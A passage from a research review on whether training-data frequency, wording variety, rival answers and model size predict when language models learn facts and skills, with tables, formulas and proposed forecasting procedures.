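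The test has other weaknesses. The words and pairs in a typical name occur about a million times each, so the results don't cover the long tail, where frequency should matter most. The study also uses Dolma as a proxy for several companies' private training data. Some late onsets are extrapolations. The one for "provide context and continuity" is 3.79 on the capability scale, while the strongest of the 14 models scored 2.6. The study shows that counts of names predict very little, but it hardly tests whether exposure to the concepts matters.

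### Facts learned in another language

A fact that is rare in Japanese may be common in English. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that named both its subject and its object.

Frequency predicted recall well on average, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer after 1.7 trillion tokens. It was less reliable for individual facts. For each language, the researchers found the threshold count that best separated recalled facts from those not recalled. The table shows how well these thresholds worked in six of the languages.

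| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite a count below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Japanese | 352 | 82% | 212 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

In Japanese, Greek and Russian, the model recalled almost every fact above the frequency threshold, but it also recalled many below it, and these account for nearly all of the rule's errors. In English, the errors went the other way, and the model failed to recall about 200 facts above the threshold.

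Liu and colleagues attribute most of the rare facts that the model unexpectedly got right in other languages to transfer from English. The model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. Many of the correct answers also involved names, which are often spelled alike in different languages and may be easier to match across scripts.

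Guessing could explain some of these successes instead, because they were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in. The explanation based on similar representations also fits the timing poorly. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model already recalled over 60% of these facts within 20,000 training steps, but the clear gap in similarity to English appeared only after about 50,000. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* taught small models invented facts and found that exposures in another language barely helped. Transfer probably occurs for some named entities, but the recall results don't establish how many of the successes it explains.

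### One wording or many

A model trained repeatedly on a sentence can learn to recite it without learning to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained models on all the biographies, then on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

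When each person had a single biography with its facts in a fixed order, the models memorised the text but scored near zero on the questions. Larger models and longer training did not help. Accuracy rose greatly when the researchers gave each person several differently worded biographies or shuffled the sentences.

The reason is that wording affects what the model connects with each fact. Suppose Anya Forger's biography always gives her birthday, then her home town, then her university. The model can predict the university from all the preceding words together, without tying it to her name, but a question supplies only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal representations and found that varied wording led the models to store facts almost entirely with the name.

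Some of the benefit extended to people with only one biography each. The models answered more questions about them correctly when a group of "celebrities" had varied biographies. How soon a model can answer questions about a rarely mentioned person may therefore depend on how varied the descriptions of famous people are.

In natural text, a fact that appears in more documents usually appears in more wordings, so counts partly capture the effect of varied wording. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) separated repetition from variety in models that answer a search query by recalling the right web page. Each page had 16 exposures, either as two queries repeated eight times each or as 16 different queries once each. Only the varied queries helped the model find the page from queries it had not seen. Repetition did help with the trained queries. After 16 exposures to each, a model with 0.6 billion parameters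 put the right page first for 67% of them, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model did after two exposures.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. After training on repeated statements, the models scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

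### Popular rivals

A model may also give a wrong answer because that answer appears with the subject more often than the correct answer does. For example, it might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of error in BERT and related models, which fill in missing words, in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*.

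They compared how often a model chose the object that appears most often with a subject and how often it chose the next most common one. Some of the sentences stated a different relation, such as "was constructed outside of", so the usual companion was probably wrong. To separate the effect of being the top companion from that of the raw count, they grouped the pairs into bands by count and calculated

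P(chosen | set to top) = Σ_c P(chosen | top, band c) × P(band c)

They made the same calculation for objects that were not the top companion and took the difference. Being the top companion raised the chance that BERT-base chose an object by 18.5 percentage points. The effect ranged from almost nothing for people's occupations to 58 points for products' manufacturers.

The researchers trained their own version of RoBERTa, a similar model, and in it this effect was only 5.8 points. That model relied more on which object usually follows a given phrase, whatever the subject (16.6 points). These estimates come from existing text, so they could be wrong if the researchers missed some other influence on the predictions.

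Later work found a related problem in models that generate text. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which one part of a question causes the model to overlook another. For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

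Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect by training models on invented sentences. Each rare statement shared most of its words with 2 to 100 others that had a different answer. If P is the number of rival statements for each rare one, the rate at which models gave the rival's answer to the rare prompt followed

R = α × log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are fitted constants and R is measured relative to how often the models answered the common prompts correctly. Each tenfold increase in rivals therefore added the same amount to the error rate. Errors also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. The fitted curves predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on other invented facts with an average relative error of 8%.

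A common fact can override a less common one even when the less common one isn't very rare. When Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo for outstanding male nurses, its list included a woman, although the less common combination appeared 5,124 times in the corpus, against 112,177 times for the more common one. The example is hand-picked, but 5,000 mentions would be plenty by the standards of the experiments with invented facts.

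Larger models made more of these errors, which seems to contradict the evidence that they learn rarer things. But the training set had at most about 20 million tokens, so even the small models probably had more capacity than they needed, and the larger models came from several families. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from the common pattern. In ordinary pretraining, the benefits of size for learning rare facts evidently outweigh this effect.

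Some of the rare answers were still in the models. The researchers scored each possible answer by

log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the overshadowed words)

which favours answers that depend on those words. With no further training, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the invented sentences from 20.8% to 46.8%. For those facts, the rivals had interfered with recall rather than prevented learning.

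### Would a better count be enough?

Better counts could probably account for some of these exceptions. For transfer between languages, a forecaster could use

effective exposures = exposures in the language + w × exposures in English

where w is how much an English exposure is worth. Suppose 50 Japanese documents and 10,000 English ones state a fact, and w is 0.05. The effective count is 550, which is above the Japanese threshold of 352 although the Japanese count is far below it. To find out whether w is really above zero, researchers could replace the English documents about some of these facts with unrelated English text and train the model again. If it could no longer recall the facts in Japanese, it had learned them from English. If its recall did not change, it was probably guessing.

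The experiments with equal exposures show that the number of exposures alone doesn't predict recall, because wording also matters. Researchers could test whether adding a count of distinct wordings is enough by varying the number of wordings and the number of repetitions separately, then checking whether the two counts together predict recall. The celebrity result suggests that they won't be enough, because it implies that recall of a fact also depends on how the corpus words other facts.

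To account for rival answers, a forecast needs to compare the count of the right answer with that of its strongest competitor. Picozzi's forecasts of when models learn facts already make this comparison. To settle whether rivals delay learning, an experiment would keep a rare fact's share of the training text fixed and replace the rival statements with unrelated text. If the model then recalled the fact sooner, the fact's own frequency could not explain the change.

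We can't yet tell whether a concept's form affects when models learn it, because the only large test counted how often concepts were named. Researchers could invent compact and diffuse criteria and add equal numbers of labelled examples of each to the training data. If models still learned one type sooner, form would be a cause separate from frequency. If the difference disappeared, the late learning of "active voice" would probably reflect a poor count of its frequency.

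Prerequisites are the most likely cause apart from frequency. Picozzi's experiment with artificial languages already showed that difficulty matters independently of frequency. To test for prerequisites, researchers could keep the number of "RUNNING" examples fixed and change how much practice the model gets at forming "running". If more practice at the simple task made the model learn the composite one sooner, a forecaster would need to know which skills depend on which, as well as how common each is. If it made no difference, frequency alone could explain the order that Liu, Sun and colleagues found.

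## Can frequency forecast the model size at which a fact or skill appears?

Kandpal and colleagues made a forecast of this kind in 2023. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They extended the line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match people or a strong system trained specifically to answer questions.

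The introduction to the same paper gives one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) without explaining the difference. This figure may refer to another model family or question set, since the researchers found similar lines for these but different required sizes. When accuracy rises this slowly, small changes in the line or the target greatly change the required size. If each tenfold increase in size adds five points of accuracy, lowering the target by 15 points makes the required model 1,000 times smaller.

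The forecast also went far beyond the range of the data. The largest BLOOM model is 314 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast was for a model 5.7 million times the size of the largest.

### How has that forecast held up?

The forecast hasn't been tested on larger versions of BLOOM, but it looks much too pessimistic for language models in general. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall about 60% of the facts from little-viewed Wikipedia pages, and leading models probably have trillions of parameters rather than quadrillions. Their questions differed from the original ones, so this doesn't show that current models match people on the original questions.

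Better data and training account for part of the improvement. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on about 12,700 facts, asking for each fact in 20 wordings, 20 times each. The models included the BLOOM family and three that the researchers trained on English web pages and Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | Facts answered correctly in at least 20% of attempts |
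|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 24% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 34% |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | 7 billion | 39% |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | 13 billion | 39% |

Changing the corpus and training recipe improved a 7-billion-parameter model more than making BLOOM 25 times larger did. One likely reason is that BLOOM's training data covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, so less of it was in English. The percentages cover slightly different sets of facts, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

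Since 2023, recipes seem to have mattered less for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on a test of mostly obscure facts. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points with each later month of release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.33 points per month. Over a year, that would match the gain from an increase in size of about 80%, so the result doesn't rule out a modest contribution from better recipes.

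Individual models also differ widely from that average. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B matched the factual knowledge of a typical model with 490 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, matched only that of a typical model with 18 billion. A forecast of the size at which a fact appears therefore has to specify the data and training recipe.

### One formula for size and frequency

Kandpal and colleagues' line used only model size, but Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They used software to check each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier, and a language model to judge whether the reference was relevant. They then multiplied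 the two results to get a score from 0 to 1.

For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the scores followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is evidently the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic, a proxy for its frequency in training data. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives an S-shaped curve that flattens as its value approaches 0 or 1 and is almost straight in the middle. The table shows the predicted scores.

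| Parameters | Topic with 32 works | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a small test of the last row, because it has 1.6 trillion parameters and the researchers did not use it to fit the formula. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. One reason for the low score may be the model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Models of this type generally scored lower than the formula predicts for their total size.

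On the nearly straight part of the curve, each tenfold increase in model size adds at most 37 points, and each tenfold increase in the number of works adds at most 11.5. The ratio of the two coefficients implies that a model must be 10^(0.46/1.48), or about two, times as large to reach the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works, and about four times as large for a topic with a hundredth as many.

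This trade-off is much less steep than the one Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies, where a fact ten times rarer needed a model six to seven times larger. The difference probably comes from what each study counted. A topic with ten times as many papers mostly has more papers to know, and each paper may be mentioned only slightly more often. The two results would agree if each paper in the larger topic were mentioned about 2.3 to 2.5 times as often. The models could also choose which references to list, so they could pick the best-known ones even on a rare topic. A trade-off measured with one proxy for frequency therefore can't be applied to another.

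Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency added 18 percentage points. The figures within single families are higher, at 74% to 94%, but each comes from only three to six models, and they appear to describe each model's average score, which is easier to predict than its score on each topic. Across all 16 models, size explained 79% of the variation in average scores.

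Smith and colleagues also used the formula to forecast the model size needed to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. They report about 50 trillion parameters, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Changing the size coefficient by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 18 trillion to 66 trillion. Even this range assumes that the same curve holds for models far larger than those used to fit it.

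### Estimating size from knowledge

If size predicts how much a model knows, a test of knowledge should reveal the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on facts such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out these facts by reasoning, so to answer correctly it must have stored them.

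Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). The fitted line gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. To measure the error, the study left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which implies about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

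Gu and colleagues had earlier made similar estimates from the page-view thresholds they found with PopQA. They put GPT-4 at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

Refusals can badly distort these estimates, because five points of accuracy correspond to about a twofold difference in size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. That gap would imply that the newer model is over 20 times smaller, but it had probably just become more cautious, since it declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions and the older model declined 15%.

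The close fit is also partly due to how the test was built. The study sorted most questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a more capable model failed where a less capable one succeeded. This removes some of the cases in which knowledge doesn't increase with size. Leaving models out of the fit doesn't correct for this, since the questions stay the same. SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, provides a more independent check. Size explained 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores, though only ten of the models had published scores.

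Results on the harder tiers suggest that Kandpal and colleagues' straight line may have had the wrong shape. Open models gained 30 points for each tenfold increase in size on the fourth tier, but only 8 on the sixth. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% on the sixth tier without step-by-step reasoning, so at that rate a model 100 times larger would score about 32%. GPT-5.5 scored 67%. It is unlikely to be 100 times larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so either accuracy rises steeply beyond a certain size or OpenAI's data and training are much better.

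The test's design exaggerates this jump, because the sixth tier consists of questions that the open model Kimi K2.5 got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. But an S-shaped curve would also produce this pattern. If the curve is S-shaped, a line fitted to models that get most of the answers wrong, as the BLOOM models did on rare questions, will overestimate the size needed to get most of them right.

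### Predicting which facts a model retains

A total score doesn't show which facts a model knows. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict this from the training corpus. They searched it for documents that mention a fact's subject s, its object o, or both, and calculated

I = P(s, o) × log₂ [ P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

where each P is a share of the documents. The measure is high when the two appear together often, and more often than chance would produce. The researchers took the logarithm of I, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and called the result MI. They then adjusted it for the number of parameters N:

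SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ N)

SMI predicts recall better than the number of shared documents does. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, SMI explained 86% of the variation in accuracy, while the shared-document count explained 60%. Among the 20% of facts with the fewest shared documents, SMI explained 76% and the count explained 5%.

A raw count of the passages that mention both a subject and an answer misses the competition between possible answers. Only 172 passages mention both the football club Csepel SC and Budapest, but these are 43% of all passages about the club, and models located its headquarters correctly 66% of the time. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million passages, but models completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time, because "France" is the more likely continuation.

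SMI is a much better guide to groups of facts than to single facts. The percentages above describe groups of facts with similar values, and averaging within groups removes much of the variation. For single facts, SMI's typical error for the same Pythia model was about 27 percentage points, compared with 30 for the shared count.

SMI also can't yet forecast the effect of model size. When MI is 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for a model with 14 million parameters and 0.491 for one with 176 billion, though the larger model is over 12,000 times the size and knows far more. The researchers handled this by fitting a separate line to each trained model's answers. The line that converts SMI to accuracy therefore comes from a model that has already been trained, although they describe the method as working before training. To make a real forecast, they could fit the lines for the smaller Pythia models, work out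 how the lines change with size, and predict the accuracy of the largest.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest that pretraining has an intrinsic upper limit, because even facts with the highest SMI were answered correctly only 53% to 63% of the time by the largest model in each of four families. Awkward wording may explain some of these errors, since their 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on birthplaces ranged from 19% to 28% depending on the phrasing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found continued gains up to 1.6 trillion parameters, which suggests that the models Jiang and colleagues tested were not close to a general limit.

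### Making a forecast step by step

The threshold law suggests a procedure for forecasting when a rare fact will appear:

1. Choose a test and a pass mark, then count how often many facts, including the target, appear in the corpus.
2. Train small models of several sizes on that corpus and find the threshold frequency for each.
3. Fit a line to the thresholds and sizes on logarithmic scales, and extend it to the size at which the threshold falls to the target's frequency.
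4. Record the forecast, train a larger model on the same corpus, and check which facts it has learned.

The main advantage of counting how often a fact appears in the training data is that the small models don't need to have learned that fact, because the line is fitted to more common ones. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's score on a narrow subject may be almost useless for predicting a larger model's, since the small model can score near zero whether it is just below the threshold or far below it.

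Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters can learn facts that appear at least once every 10 million tokens, and a target fact is 100 times rarer, appearing once every billion tokens. With Gu and colleagues' predicted exponent of 1.283, the model would need to be 100^(1/1.283), or about 36, times as large to learn it. With their measured exponent of 1.152, it would need to be about 54 times as large. The table also shows how a threefold error in the count changes these estimates.

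| Exponent | Target's true frequency | Model size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.283 | three times higher than counted | 15 billion |
| 1.283 | as counted | 36 billion |
| 1.152 | as counted | 54 billion |
| 1.152 | three times lower than counted | 141 billion |

A threefold error in the count changes the forecast model size by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, no matter how far the forecast extends. Uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends. For a fact 10,000 times rarer than the threshold, the two exponents give model sizes about 1,300 and 3,000 times larger.

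The uncertainty in the exponent is probably greater. In Gu and colleagues' runs with equally common biographies, a model six times larger learned facts only three to four times rarer than the smaller model did. If that relation held over the whole range, the target in this example would need a model several hundred times larger, possibly more than a thousand times. The larger model may have needed longer training than it got in those runs, so a forecaster would also have to check that longer training no longer lowers the thresholds.

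An error that affects every count equally does no harm. If only a third of the counted documents state the fact, for common and rare facts alike, the target is still 100 times rarer than the threshold. But that share can differ between facts, which distorts the forecast. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models scored 26 points higher on the names of prominent entities than on their founding years, compared with 4 points higher for obscure entities. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge without giving its opening year. If a forecaster used mentions of the bridge as the count for both facts, the forecast for the year would be far too optimistic.

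Even a perfect count would not capture how facts differ in difficulty. The procedure is therefore better suited to forecasting the share of facts at a given frequency that a model will learn than to forecasting whether it will learn a particular fact. A fair test would compare it with a simple baseline, such as extrapolating the small models' average accuracy to larger models without using counts.

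Gu and colleagues came closest to completing the procedure for real facts. Their line for released models predicted the thresholds of OLMo models. This tested whether the line applied to a different model family, not whether it extended to larger models. The test also used page views instead of counts from the training text.

### From facts to skills

Skills can have thresholds too. Besides testing models on calculating slopes, Gu and colleagues tested them on finding the largest of 30 numbers, a task with 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. Accuracy again jumped as model size or the share of mathematical text increased. In one run, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, so it must have learned a method. But the researchers did not measure the exponent that describes how quickly the threshold for either skill falls as models grow, so a forecaster has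 to assume that skills follow the same law as facts.

Predicting when a natural skill will appear is much harder, and the closest studies do not do it from counts made before training. Huang and colleagues injected artificial tasks because natural ones take too many forms to count. Chan and colleagues studied a natural skill, comparing the areas of countries, which OLMo-2 models learned at 13 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. They compare this critical size to the minimum share of comparisons that their small models needed, but they observed that size only after the models had been trained.

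If the law for facts applied to this skill, the thresholds at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would differ by only a factor of about two. To predict that the skill would appear at the larger size but not the smaller, a forecaster would therefore need to know both the threshold and the amount of relevant text to within about a factor of two. Chan and colleagues' 163-million-parameter models needed comparisons to make up somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1% of the training data, so their threshold is known only to within a factor of ten. Under the law, the threshold for a 13-billion-parameter model would be 155 to 275 times lower, or between about 0.4 and 6.5 tokens per million. The small models also trained on about 2 billion tokens, while OLMo-2 trained on trillions.

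It is also unclear which text should count toward a skill's frequency. The sentence "Brazil is larger than Peru" demonstrates the comparison, while a table of areas supplies facts needed to make it. Counting only direct comparisons would miss some of the text the model learns from, but counting every mention of a country would mostly track the model's early shortcut of choosing the more familiar country.

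Most companies don't publish their training data, so forecasters have to use substitutes. Kandpal and colleagues estimated document counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a small open corpus. These substitutes work fairly well for facts but may not for skills, because developers deliberately vary the amount of code and mathematics in their data.

Synthetic text adds exposures that a count of web pages would miss. For example, the short entries that Gu and colleagues added to real biographies greatly increased the number of facts learned. Post-training can also add practice at a skill or change how readily a model uses what it knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17 points, about as much as a twelvefold increase in size would, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 11.

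Better training also seems to reduce the model size needed for skills much faster than the size needed for facts. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, while scores on the two tests of factual recall barely changed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a given skill would fall about elevenfold in a year. Some of the gains may come from models reasoning longer before they answer, but any estimate of the critical size for a skill would still soon be out of date.

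Two models with the same size and training data can also differ by chance in what they learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested Pythia models trained from ten random starting points at each size. Each task was a single prompt, such as a repeated sequence for the model to continue. Some small models learned a task while others of the same size never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing still varied.

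A count can't predict which of these runs will succeed. A forecast for a single skill should therefore give a probability, or the model size at which half of runs are expected to learn it. Averages over many items vary less between runs. When Gu and colleagues repeated their 70-million-parameter biography runs with three random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was never much above 3 points, and the jump always occurred at about the same share of biographies.

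### Forecasts that don't use counts

Developers can also forecast a skill from the performance of smaller models. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI recorded predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before it had finished training the model. This method avoids most of the difficulties of counting, because the smaller models have already learned from whatever the corpus contains. It works best when the smaller models solve some of the problems, or when the probability they give to correct answers rises before they start getting them right. Developers have nothing to extrapolate from if the smaller models show no sign of progress.

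Researchers can predict a large model's average loss from smaller models, then use the relation between loss and test scores to predict its abilities. This works better for broad tests, whose scores depend on many things a model has learned, than for a single rare fact or skill, because learning one barely changes the average loss.

Forecasts could combine loss with frequency counts. Picozzi found that two Pythia models of different sizes knew almost the same number of facts at equal loss, so loss might predict how many facts a model will know, while counts help to predict which ones.

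Forecasters could also fine-tune small models by training them further on examples of the task. A model that fails at the task may succeed after a little fine-tuning, which would give forecasters a signal at a smaller size. They would then need to use tasks that larger models can already do to estimate how much fine-tuning lowers the size at which a skill appears. This method doesn't require access to the pretraining corpus. But fine-tuning supplies examples that may be scarce in the corpus, so a small model could do well at a task that a much larger one would rarely encounter in pretraining. Counting relevant examples in the corpus would help identify those cases.
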